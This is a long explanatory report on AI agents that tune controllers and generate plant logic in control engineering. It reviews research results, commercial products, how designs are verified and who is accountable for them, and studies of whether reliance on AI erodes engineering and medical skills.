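# AI agents in control engineering: what skills engineers need and who is accountable for the designs

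## How AI agents design control systems, and what engineers did before

Control engineering keeps physical processes on target, for example by holding a room at 20 °C or the liquid in a chemical tank at a safe level. The algorithm that does this, called the controller, reads measurements from the process and sets the valves, motors or other actuators that influence it. For most of the field's history, people worked out the algorithm on paper or with numerical software, then programmed it into an industrial computer. Since about 2023, engineers have been trying out language models on both jobs. An agent here is a language model that plans steps, calls tools such as solvers or compilers, and revises its work based on the results. Using such agents raises practical questions about how much control engineering a person must still know to use them well, and who is accountable when a wrong design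 could injure someone.

### Feedback and the PID formula

In cruise control, the driver sets a speed, say 100 km/h, and a sensor measures the actual speed. The controller uses the difference between the two, called the error, to adjust the throttle. The car speeds up or slows down, the sensor measures again, and the loop repeats. *ControlAgent* (Guo, Keivan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same example to explain why a good control loop is hard to design. Hills and gusts push the speed off target, the throttle has a limited range, and the mathematical model behind the design never quite matches the real vehicle.

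The most widely used controllers in industry follow the PID formula, short for proportional, integral and derivative:

u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(τ) dτ + Kd · de(t)/dt

Here e(t) is the error at time t and u(t) is the command to the actuator. The proportional term multiplies the current error by Kp. If the car is 4 km/h slow and Kp is 2, the throttle opens by 8 percentage points. This term alone leaves the car slightly slow on a long hill, because it adds throttle only while there is an error. The integral term adds up the error since the start, so the throttle keeps opening until the car is no longer slow. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. It eases the throttle off as the car nears the set speed, which limits overshoot.

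Tuning means choosing the three gains, Kp, Ki and Kd, to meet conflicting aims. Guo and colleagues manage the conflict using two measures, settling time and phase margin. Settling time is how long the process takes to come within a few per cent of its final value and stay there. Phase margin is how much additional lag, in degrees, the loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, so it roughly indicates how wrong the engineer's model can safely be. Tuning for faster settling usually reduces the phase margin.

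A language model can propose gains directly. In *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1 a simple oscillating process and asked for a rise time under one second with less than 20% overshoot. It returned Kp = 10.25, Ki = 48.6 and Kd = 1.4. In simulation, the process rose in under a second and overshot by about 20%, which is right at the limit. Someone still has to look at the plot and decide whether that is acceptable.

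### From control narrative to running plant

A plant contains many such loops and a lot of yes-or-no logic (for example, a pump must not start unless a valve is open). Two kinds of industrial computer run them. A programmable logic controller (PLC) typically controls one machine or production line. A distributed control system (DCS) connects many controllers across a refinery or power station. A large DCS can have dozens of controllers and hundreds of thousands of sensors and actuators, according to *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a study from the automation company ABB on generating plant logic from prose. The computer works in cycles of perhaps 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. In each cycle, it reads every input, runs the logic once and writes every output.

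Control engineers receive the customer's requirements as a control narrative, a prose document that describes how the plant should behave. Engineering contractors write the narrative, which can run from 5 pages to more than 500, and avoid tying it to one vendor's system so that several vendors can bid. It usually comes with a list of signals and a set of piping drawings. Because the narrative is written in prose, it may be vague or contradict itself, and the engineer has to catch these problems.

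One of the narratives in the ABB study concerns a reactor in a fertiliser plant. Two streams flow into the reactor, one of them acid, and a ratio controller with the tag FFIC-102 keeps the streams in proportion. A transmitter, LT-104, measures the level in the tank. The narrative links the two devices: the controller may admit acid "only when the reactor level is above 20% and below 90%" of what the tank can hold. That sentence implies an interlock, which is logic that blocks or stops an action when a stated condition is unsafe:

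acid permitted = (level > 20%) AND (level < 90%)

The engineer builds this as a function block diagram, a graphical program in which boxes stand for ready-made functions and lines carry signals between them. The boxes come from a vendor's library, and the engineer's job is to pick the right ones, set their parameters and connect them. For the reactor the chain runs roughly as follows:

1. An analog input block for LT-104, with its low alarm at 20 and its high alarm at 90.
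2. An OR block that joins the two alarms, followed by a NOT block, so that the signal is true only while neither alarm is on.
3. The ratio control block FFIC-102, which may run only while that signal is true.
4. Two PID blocks, FIC-101 and FIC-102, which take their instructions from the ratio controller and hold each flow at its target.
5. Two valve blocks, FV-101 and FV-102, which move the actual valves.

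The full diagram for this one section of the narrative has 11 function blocks, 32 data connections and 24 parameters. Koziolek and colleagues estimate that the manual work takes one to two hours per section, not counting testing. Ten control engineers can spend more than a year on a mid-sized plant.

Testing starts with a colleague checking the diagram against the narrative. The engineer then runs the logic on a simulated controller, raises the simulated level past 90% and watches whether the acid valve shuts. Commissioning repeats this process on the real plant. The engineer loads the program, confirms that each instrument's signal reaches the right address, deliberately trips the interlocks, and retunes the loops against real flows, which seldom behave as they did in the model. Experienced engineers learned much of what they know about a plant during commissioning.

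### The agent's design loop

ControlAgent, which Guo and colleagues published in 2024, automated the tuning part of this work and set the pattern for later systems. The user supplies a transfer function (a formula for how the process responds to its input) and requirements for stability, settling time and phase margin. A central agent reads the request and assigns it to a specialist agent for that type of process. The specialist follows written instructions that summarize control engineers' practice and proposes settings such as the crossover frequency, which governs how quickly the loop reacts. A Python tool then calculates the gains and measures the loop's performance. If the loop misses a requirement, the program adds the failed attempt and its shortcomings to the specialist's next prompt. In one published run, the third attempt met the requirements, with a settling time under 0.3 seconds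 and a phase margin above 70°.

Guo and colleagues tested ControlAgent, running on GPT-4o, on 500 simulated tasks after human experts had confirmed that the requirements were achievable. It succeeded on every first-order stable process (the simplest kind), on 96.8% of trials with second-order unstable processes, which run away if nothing controls them, and on 82.0% of trials with higher-order processes. GPT-4o with a single prompt succeeded on only 2.0% of the higher-order trials. PIDtune, a conventional tuning tool from the software company MathWorks that needs a person to choose the crossover frequency, succeeded on 50.0% of them, though it beat ControlAgent on processes with a delay.

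The researchers also tested the system with parts removed. On simple processes with a slow required response, success fell from 100% to 4.0% without the repeated attempts, to 71.2% without the Python tool, and to 56.4% without the written instructions. The drop without the instructions shows that the agent's tuning skill depended partly on know-how that engineers had put into its prompt.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Control Scientist*, moved the starting point back from a formula to ordinary language. Their first agent turns phrases such as "avoid overshoot" into numerical limits and builds a model of the process. A second agent works out which features of the process matter, a time delay for instance, then writes the controller code and corrects it until it passes checks of syntax and of control theory. The third handles tuning, but it does not guess gains. It decides what to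 reward and where to search, and a numerical optimiser does the searching, since language models are unreliable at fine arithmetic. The tests used a harder version of the ControlAgent task set, with 50 simulated cases of each type:

| Type of process | AI Control Scientist | ControlAgent | PIDtune |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, stable | 98% | 98% | 56% |
| Second-order, stable | 98% | 98% | 82% |
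| First-order, unstable | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Second-order, unstable | 90% | 74% | 12% |
| With time delay | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Higher-order | 74% | 54% | 50% |

The gain is almost entirely on the hard problems. ControlAgent scored 54% on higher-order processes in this study, against 82.0% in its own paper. Scores depend on the task set, so only comparisons within one study mean much. The default model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, already old by then, and a stronger model might do better, but that is not certain. When Wang and colleagues substituted the much larger Qwen3-235B, success rose to 98% on second-order unstable processes but stayed at 74% on the higher-order group.

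In the paper's worked example, the brief allowed 15.1% overshoot and a settling time of 5.3 seconds. The agent's controller overshot by 4.8% and settled in 0.1 seconds. Settling about fifty times faster than required would normally take very large actuator commands, which overshoot and settling time don't measure. An engineer who has seen a real valve stick would probably ask how large those commands were.

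### Three uses, and which of them are on sale

Besides tuning controllers, engineers now use these models to write plant logic (the interlocks and sequences that a PLC runs) and to produce the documents around it, such as function block diagrams, project structures or the specification itself. All of this happens before the plant runs, so someone can check the result first. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey a different arrangement, in which the model keeps adjusting targets while the plant is running. They argue that the model should act only as a slow supervisor above a fast controller with proven stability.

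Plant logic is harder for the models than the tuning results might suggest. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected generated programs to a simulated plant and checked whether the machines finished the job. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96% of easy cases, which involve a single function, but in only 24.51% of hard cases, where independent jobs compete for the same equipment. Four research workflows that add checking steps around the model did not consistently improve the results. One was *SemaPLC* (2026), an agent that may declare a program complete only after the program passes its checks.

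Vendors are still selling this kind of assistance. The German company Siemens has the furthest-reaching product, the Eigen Engineering Agent, which Digital Engineering (2026) described as commercially available in April. Siemens reports pilots at more than 100 companies in 19 countries, work done two to five times faster, and "up to 80 percent higher solution quality", but doesn't explain how it measured quality. According to Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work*, the agent can build a complete project from a plain-language description of a machine.

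Its American competitor Rockwell Automation is a little behind. In October, Rockwell launched FactoryTalk Conductor, in which engineers start tasks with a written prompt (Lagonsin, 2026, *Rockwell launches AI orchestration platform for factories*). On 3 December, it announced a demonstration of an agent that writes PLC code without a cloud connection (Rockwell Automation, 2026). EconoTimes (2026) noted in *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* that Rockwell and NVIDIA gave no results for code quality or safety.

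| Product | Company | Design work | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Copilot, Eigen Engineering Agent | Siemens | PLC code; in Eigen also operator screens, device set-up and whole projects | On sale |
| TwinCAT Chat, TwinCAT CoAgent | Beckhoff | Writes and explains control code in a chat | Vendor product |
| Automation Studio Copilot | B&R | Writes and explains control code in a chat | Vendor product |
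| FactoryTalk Conductor | Rockwell Automation | PLC code and related engineering tasks | Sale expected in early 2027 |
| Spec2Control | ABB | Function block diagrams from control narratives | Research system; ABB began building it into its own tools in 2025 |

Some products called AI agents do work other than designing control systems. Emerson's Ovation AI Agents, for example, help plant operators resolve problems, according to Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026).

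Commercial products already write plant logic, and diagram generation is on its way to becoming a commercial product. ControlAgent and AI Control Scientist are still research systems, with results only from simulation. Having a model write the specification is also mostly a research practice. Koziolek and colleagues, for example, used one to produce the ten narratives on which they tested their system. The research systems have test results, but *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) points out that the commercial copilots lack controlled evaluation data.

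Kersting and Benndorf of the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA built an assistant for a small machine that sorts coloured discs. The assistant has four levels of access: advice, code, compilation and deployment to the machine. Only the engineer can start each step. They found that the model needed more than the signal list to write suitable code. Someone also had to explain where the disc magazines stood and which way the belt ran.

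### Checking a design and answering for it

Verification checks whether a design meets its specification. For the reactor, that means confirming that acid stops at 90% and cannot flow at 15%. Software can do a good deal of this, and formal synthesis, which derives a controller from a specification in mathematical notation, aims to guarantee from the start that the controller meets that specification. Validation checks whether the specification and the design meet the real need, which is less clear for the reactor. Koziolek and colleagues explain the two limits in the reactor sentence as protection against overflow and underflow. The upper limit does guard against overflow, but shutting an inlet cannot raise the level in a low tank, so the lower limit presumably has some other purpose, perhaps to keep acid out of a nearly empty vessel. The sentence also leaves open how operators are supposed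 to refill the reactor after a shutdown, so a diagram could implement it perfectly without solving that problem.

Kim and colleagues found a generated program that failed in this way when handing a workpiece over to a receiver. The agent wrote both the program and the properties for checking it, and both required the receiver to confirm receipt before the gripper let go. In the plant, the gripper has to let go before the receiver confirms, so the program passed its checks but the workpiece never moved. Further verification against those properties would not have exposed the error, because they contained the same misreading as the code. Automation World's *Using AI In Large-Scale Control System Migrations* (2026) accordingly leaves validation to the engineers and gives the AI the repetitive work.

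Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a design to a client, regulator, profession or court. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, is only one form of accountability. If the reactor overflows, an employer or its insurer may pay the damages, but the engineer still has to explain to a licensing board why acid was flowing at 95%. If an operator spots the rising level and shuts the valve by hand, there may be no harm to pay for, but the client will still want to know who checked the interlock, and how.

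## The view that engineers will specify and check instead of designing

When an agent draws the reactor's function block diagram, an engineer still has to tell it what the reactor should do, describe the plant, settle what an unclear sentence in the control narrative means, and decide whether the finished diagram is right. Several tool researchers and professional bodies argue that engineers' work will shift to these tasks, and that they will need different skills but not fewer.

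Control engineers no longer have to program the PID algorithm, because vendors supply it in ready-made blocks. If agents also take over connecting the blocks, knowing what the plant needs should become more valuable.

### The skills said to gain value

Koziolek, Gruener and Ashiwal (2023), researchers at ABB, suggested an early version of this view in *ChatGPT for PLC/DCS Control Logic Generation*. They gave ChatGPT 100 control engineering tasks, ranging from interlocks to start-up sequences. It wrote detailed programs when the requests were specific, but only generic fragments when they were vague. Some answers contained subtle errors, so experienced engineers still had to oversee the work. The researchers proposed that engineers trained in writing prompts would be much more productive than untrained ones, but left it to others to test this. They also noted that an experienced engineer can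 often write the code faster than describe it, because code is more compact than prose.

The International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body that develops standards for the field, treats AI as an addition to human expertise and wants people to remain responsible for decisions. In 2025, it also called for education programmes to include AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026), a review of a neighbouring field, goes further and argues that AI and data science should be mandatory for future engineers, alongside skills that AI cannot replicate.

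For a control engineer, the remaining work comes down to four skills:

- Stating requirements precisely. "Keep the reactor safe" leaves the agent guessing, while "stop the acid above 90%" does not.
- Supplying knowledge of the plant that the documents leave out. Kersting and Benndorf, for instance, had to tell their model which sensor reading meant that a disc magazine was loaded.
- Resolving ambiguity, for example by asking the customer how operators should refill the reactor after a shutdown.
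- Judging whether a design that matches the narrative will also work in the plant.

### Spec2Control, from prose to diagram

ABB's Spec2Control puts this division of labour into practice. Language models carry out the first four of its seven steps under an engineer's supervision:

1. The program splits the narrative into sections that the model can handle. In the prototype, the engineer chooses how to split it.
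2. It extracts the text of one section. The section on the fertiliser reactor has 3,826 characters and mentions ten devices.
3. The model picks the function blocks it needs from the vendor's library, and a control strategy from a list of about a dozen. If the strategy is unclear, it can ask the engineer to decide.
4. The model writes the diagram as text, using separate prompts for blocks, connections, settings, interlocks and alarms. A final prompt checks that the result is complete.
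5. Conventional software turns the text into a drawn diagram.
6. The engineer opens the diagram in a programming tool, corrects it, adds logic that the narrative did not cover, and tests it.
7. The engineer loads the program onto the controller.

ABB could not publish its customers' narratives, so Koziolek and colleagues tested the system on the ten synthetic ones. A language model had written three of them from piping drawings and seven from textbook descriptions, and experienced control engineers had checked that they were realistic. The narratives cover plants as different as a refinery and a paper mill, and each of their 65 sections served as a test case. The researchers ran the tests with GPT-5 and a simplified library of 13 function blocks, then compared the output with reference diagrams that experts had reviewed.

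| Part of the diagram | Correct |
|---|---|
| Choice of control strategy | 100% |
| Function blocks for that strategy | 99.6% |
| Connections for that strategy | 98.6% |
| Alarm settings | 97.1% (168 of 173) |

The model made only a few mistakes. It left out a control valve in the paper mill, and it fed one valve's feedback signal into a PID controller, which the experts considered wrong. It also missed some alarm values and made up others.

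The 98.6% figure covers only part of the wiring. Koziolek and colleagues left out the "glue logic", meaning the yes-or-no conditions, timers and arithmetic that link the main blocks. Their reason is fair, since engineers can build glue logic correctly in many ways and a generated version would match the reference only by chance. But this leaves most of the wiring without a score. The reference diagram for a furnace in the steel plant has 65 connections, and the comparison covers four of them. Across all 65 diagrams, it covers about three connections per diagram. The OR and NOT blocks that hold back the reactor's acid are also glue logic. The researchers report that the model turned interlock sentences into correct conditions, but they give no count.

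The model had more trouble with some safety features because the simplified library had no easy way to express them. One example is a permission that applies only between two limits, like the reactor's 20% and 90%. The model either improvised its own logic for these features or omitted them. Koziolek and colleagues attribute this to the library, which they plan to improve. They did not run the diagrams against a simulated plant, but rely on the pre-tested blocks and on the simulation and acceptance tests that projects already require. An omitted feature is hard to spot on a diagram because there is no faulty block to see, so the reviewer has to know from the narrative or from experience that it should be there.

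The system completed all 65 cases without human help. However, the researchers had reviewed the narratives beforehand, and they expect other narratives to contain inconsistencies that an engineer has to resolve with the author. The test therefore left out some of the work that is supposed to become more important. Even so, when the researchers' scripts flagged a wrong choice of function block, the cause was usually a gap or ambiguity in the narrative that allowed more than one valid diagram.

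ABB also tried Spec2Control on customer projects, including a desalination plant, the water supply for an offshore converter station, and an asphalt plant. Koziolek and colleagues report that, for self-contained sections with a single control strategy, the quality was the same as in the main test, but they give no figures. Spec2Control does not yet handle sequences such as start-up and shutdown. For some narratives, a person had to pick out the passages that belonged together. Each vendor library needed its own set of prompts, and the researchers had to interview experienced engineers to learn how to use the libraries well. The tool now contains those engineers' knowledge of how to build with the libraries, and someone will have to update it when the libraries change.

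### Where the engineer's time goes

Koziolek and colleagues report that Spec2Control saves 94–96% of human labour. They arrive at this by comparing five minutes of correcting a generated diagram with 85.6–128.4 minutes of building one by hand. The calculation leaves out the time needed to check that the diagram does what the narrative means, on the grounds that both methods require it. They put this review at a median of 42.8 minutes per section. Adding it to both sides gives a different picture:

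| Minutes per section | By hand | With Spec2Control |
|---|---|---|
| Building the diagram | 85.6–128.4 | 0 |
| Correcting generated errors | – | 5 |
| Reviewing the meaning | 42.8 | 42.8 |
| Total | 128.4–171.2 | 47.8 |
| Review as a share of the total | 25–33% | about 90% |

The saving falls to about 63–72%, which is still large. Model use costs only about $0.63 per section, so it hardly affects the saving. In eight hours of this work, an engineer would spend more than seven hours reviewing, up from two to three now.

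All these times are estimates, since nobody timed an engineer building or reviewing the diagrams. The researchers allowed a fixed review time for each element, such as one minute per connection, which gave 19.4 to 114.7 minutes depending on the section. They then assumed that building a diagram by hand takes two to three times as long as reviewing it. The percentages therefore depend heavily on that multiplier, and on the assumption that a generated diagram takes no longer to review than a colleague's. If reviewing a generated diagram took twice as long, the saving would fall to 29–47%.

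Reviews of generated diagrams may take longer, whether or not reviewers find the errors. When an engineer builds a diagram by hand and a colleague checks it, two people have read the narrative closely, and the reviewer can ask the builder why a block is there. With a generated diagram, the reviewer may be the first person to read the narrative closely.

### Reports from real projects

Savings on real projects seem to vary widely. *SemaPLC* reports an average 45% cut in PLC development time on internal projects where engineers used its agent. A typical custom project takes about one person-month of programming and debugging, so a cut of that size saves roughly two weeks. In one case, a team expected to work overtime before a holiday but finished the customer's PLC code in a day. These figures come from project reports and have no comparison group.

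In *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, Fares and Herbold (2025) first tested a language model on small edits to robot programs from AKE Technologies, a company that automates production lines. The model was about 99% accurate at changing a single argument, such as a speed. It was about 91% accurate at adding an offset to a position, given several attempts, and 77–83% accurate at reversing a movement.

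In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) then gave an agent to four of the company's engineers, each with at least seven years' experience with the robot simulation software. The engineers worked on six types of everyday task, such as fixing bugs and reversing a robot's path. Each did half of the tasks with the agent and half without it, then swapped eight weeks later. One engineer missed the second day. They finished 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. The programs finished with the agent also worked less well on average, according to the team lead, who knew which ones those were.

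None of the four attempts to reverse a path with the agent finished in time, even though the model had managed this kind of edit fairly well on its own. The engineers had used the agent for everything, even adding a comma. The agent kept rewriting large parts of the program, and in long conversations it drifted away from correct versions. It also could not see the simulated robot. Three of the four successes came on the most repetitive task, writing movements between every pair of positions on a list.

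The study supports part of the argument about skills. On the second day, the engineers' most common problem with the agent was explaining the task to it. Fares and Herbold also conclude that experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots. The engineer who used AI almost daily finished two tasks with the agent, the one with 14 years of experience with the simulation software finished one, and the one who rarely or never used AI finished none. But the daily AI user was also faster than the engineer who rarely or never used AI on five of six tasks without the agent, so general ability could explain the difference. Because of the company's confidentiality rules, the agent had to run on a local server, using GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from 2025. A current leading model would probably do better.

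### Whether users still need control theory

If only specifying and checking remain, people without training in control might be able to do them. *LLM-Agent-Controller* (Zahedifar, Mirghasemi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system designed for users with no prior knowledge of control theory. The user describes a problem in plain language, and a supervising agent coordinates specialist agents for modelling, design, analysis and simulation. The system solved 83% of general tasks, and the individual agents succeeded 87% of the time on average.

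That makes control design easier to start, but a user without control theory has little way of telling which 17% of the answers are wrong. Such a user may also not know what to ask for. Someone who has never heard of phase margin will not specify one, so the agent will decide how much error in the process model the loop should tolerate. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) makes the narrower claim that a model with suitable tools can evaluate possible actions without the operator needing deep control expertise. An operator can reasonably know less theory than the engineer who set the process's operating limits.

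Automated tuning shows how much knowledge the request itself has to contain. Ares-Milian, Provan and Quinones-Grueiro (2025), in *Automating Control System Design*, list decisions that experts usually still make before an optimiser can start:

- the constraints, such as a level that a tank must never exceed
- the search space, which is the range of settings the optimiser may try
- the cost function, a formula that scores each attempt and so determines what counts as good control
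- the pairing of measurements with actuators, for example which pump responds to which tank level
- the order in which to tune the loops, where one loop affects another

In one example, three tanks each have their own pump. Tank 1 drains into tank 3 below it, and a pipe lets water flow both ways between tanks 2 and 3. An engineer should tune tank 1 first, because the other two don't affect it. Once tank 1 is under control, its level won't disturb the others while the engineer tunes them. The order matters most in larger systems with strong flows between the tanks. In simulations, the right order reduced the control error by up to 52% for four tanks in a cascade but made little difference for two tanks.

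Ares-Milian and colleagues then asked two Claude models to choose the pairings and the tuning order. The models were right in more than 97% of correctly formatted answers, across 100 attempts at each tank layout. This suggests that a language model can take over some of the expert's decisions. However, the researchers had told the models which tank stood above which, and their instructions for choosing the order included the sentence "Upstream control loops should be tuned first", which is most of what an expert would know about the problem. The models were reliably applying a rule that an expert had supplied. Guo and colleagues had similarly written engineers' know-how into ControlAgent's instructions. People still made the other three decisions, and the tests covered only systems of tanks.

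A newcomer can now get a working controller for many textbook problems. But for a plant where a mistake could hurt someone, engineers still need control theory to specify the controller and to check it. They may do fewer calculations by hand, but they still have to know which quantities to limit and what a worrying result looks like.

### What engineers and students say about skills

*Skill Development, Maintenance, Erosion, and Revaluation* (Oviedo-Trespalacios, Laksanadjaja and Torkamaan, 2026) reports on interviews with 38 professionals in the Netherlands, about 13% of them in engineering or technical roles. Roughly half said that AI had changed which skills mattered. They placed less value on routine drafting and some technical work, and more on oversight, validation and writing prompts. One engineer reported spending less time on familiar tasks and more on tasks that taught something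 new. About 70% of the interviewees also described situations in which AI had not noticeably changed their skills, in some cases because they rarely used it or checked everything it produced.

Evidence from software also supports this view. *Opportunities and Limitations of GenAI in RE* (2026) surveyed requirements engineers, whose job of specifying what software should do resembles writing a control narrative. Of those surveyed, 90% agreed that their skills would need to change. They mentioned understanding how AI works, writing prompts and critically evaluating the output. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a review of earlier studies, describes programmers moving from writing code to reviewing it.

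Engineering students also rate general abilities highly, though this is weaker evidence about the effects of AI than it might seem. *Reimagining Engineering Competencies in the Generative AI Era* (Feyijimi, Johnson and Martin, 2026) reports a survey of 80 final-year mechanical engineering students at an American university in autumn 2024. The students rated the importance of 36 kinds of knowledge, skill and ability from 1 to 5. Critical thinking averaged 4.90, communication 4.89 and teamwork 4.85, while knowledge of information technology averaged 4.00. (The paper's abstract gives slightly lower averages for the top three.) Only 3.8% of the students used generative AI every day. They rated what matters in an engineering career, not what AI had changed, and might well have given similar answers ten years earlier.

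None of these studies includes employers' accounts of what they look for when hiring control engineers. The interviews and surveys record what people believe about their skills, which may differ from what they can do. Even among the Dutch professionals, about 80% expected AI to weaken professional skills over time. That matters for engineers who mainly specify and check, because noticing a missing interlock takes much the same knowledge as designing one.

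## The view that reliance erodes the expertise that checking needs

Critics argue that when agents do the design work and engineers check it, the profession loses the knowledge that checking requires. The engineers who now check the work learned to do it by hand, but their successors may not. This argument began in process control, long before language models.

### Bainbridge's argument

This view comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by a psychologist in a control engineering journal. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the plant's operators, who must watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. Taking over is the hardest part of the job because it happens only when something has gone wrong. Operators then need more skill than usual, but they no longer get the everyday practice that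 used to build it.

Moving a process to a new level by hand is a skill that fades without use. Experienced operators make a few well-timed adjustments, and the process settles quickly. Inexperienced ones overcorrect, so it swings above and below the target. A skilled operator who has only been watching may have lost the sense of how much to adjust, and when, and so perform like a beginner. Such an operator also can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections.

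Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that operators would remember much from classroom teaching alone. Many automated plants of the time still had operators who had once controlled them by hand. Bainbridge reported some concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations would lack.

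Bainbridge was writing about plant operators, and part of the argument depends on time pressure. An operator may have seconds to respond to a fault, whereas an engineer reviewing the fertiliser reactor's diagram can take an afternoon, rerun the simulation or phone the customer. The point about knowledge applies better to engineers. An engineer who wires an interlock, watches it fail in simulation and works out why learns something about reactors. Someone who only reads finished diagrams gets less of that feedback, and even less as the agent improves, because there are fewer mistakes to learn from. Bainbridge similarly concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training.

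### Forgetting and never learning

Deskilling can mean that an experienced engineer forgets how to design an interlock, or that a beginner never learns. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* is named after the second problem and describes it as the more awkward one for employers, who are already hiring fewer beginners.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) treats expertise as specific to a domain. An engineer with twenty years in refineries is a beginner with a new vendor's block library, and might forget one skill while failing to learn another.

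Neither loss is easy to see in ordinary project data. Fan points out that records of AI use show what people produce with the tool, and mostly cover people who are already skilled. Measuring what they can do without the tool requires taking it away. *SemaPLC* reports a 45% cut in development time from real projects, but that figure doesn't show whether the engineers were gaining skill, losing it or staying as they were.

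### What beginners learn with AI help

The best evidence about beginners comes from programming and education. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers used Python every week but had never used Trio. A randomly chosen half could ask an assistant running GPT-4o, which could supply complete solutions. All 52 then took a quiz on the library without AI.

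The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. The paper reports this gap as 17%, but it is about 15% of the available points. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations (SD), which is a large effect. SD measures how much people's scores vary and allows rough comparisons across studies. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked participants to find errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone. The comparison by question type was not in the original analysis plan, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap, but debugging is the skill closest to reviewing a generated design.

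The programmers had access only to a chat assistant, for at most 35 minutes of coding. The researchers did not test agents, but they expect larger losses with them, because a person who doesn't have to compose questions thinks less about the task.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In each trial, one group could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave this group and a control group three more problems.

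| Trial | People analysed | Correct after AI help | Correct in control group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 0.45 SD |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 0.20 SD |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 0.42 SD |

The first trial excluded people who solved too few of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers. The second trial screened people with a test beforehand instead, and the gap shrank by more than half, so 0.20 SD is probably the better estimate for fractions. In the first and third trials, people who had lost the assistant also skipped more problems than the control group. Their pay did not depend on correct answers, so they had less reason to persist than an engineer whose name is on a drawing. Liu and colleagues note that the sessions lasted only 10 to 15 minutes and that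 they tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day.

One careful experiment suggests instead that AI can help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI for this task answered 7.2 percentage points more questions correctly on a later test without AI than students who were not (0.28 SD). Some of them broke the test rules, which may explain about a fifth of the gain. After a week, with no rule-breaking, they were still 3.9 points ahead, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. The researchers also pooled 14 other studies of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 SD.

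The kind of task may explain why these results differ. Students can learn facts about carbon capture by reading and asking questions, and those with AI spent more time doing that and less time writing. Learning to program or work with fractions takes practice. Tuning a loop or wiring an interlock is probably more like programming, so the discouraging results seem more relevant to control engineers than the pooled average. But this relies on a judgement about how similar the tasks are, and Fan concludes from a wider set of studies that none supports a claim about the whole population in either direction. Learning has been measured only in small experiments, not in the large datasets.

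### Experienced professionals

The best-known evidence on whether reliance on AI erodes existing skill comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. The centres used the system on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

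Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, working without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The true fall was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. A fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the new system, so something else that changed over those months could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 in periods of about the same length. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the study has no record of how long they spent looking. Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, regards the missing times as important in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence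 in Colonoscopy*, and suspects that the two groups of patients still differed in ways the adjustment missed.

Another of the study's figures also suggests that something besides lost skill affected the results. With the AI switched on, the centres found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had found a few months earlier with no AI. Since these systems usually raise detection, a change in the patients or the workload would be a natural explanation. Three months is also a short time to forget a skill practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who had come to rely on the system were less motivated and focused without it. If so, the remedy might differ from the remedy for forgetting.

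A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, planned the comparison in advance and followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. For the seven inexperienced doctors, AI raised the share of examinations in which they found polyps of at least 5 mm from 31.9% to 39.5%, and the share was 36.3% after the researchers removed it. Once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, the before and after figures were practically the same. A 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, accordingly calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. There is even less evidence on doctors who train with AI from the start. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pools five trials,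 names their later unaided performance as the priority question for research.

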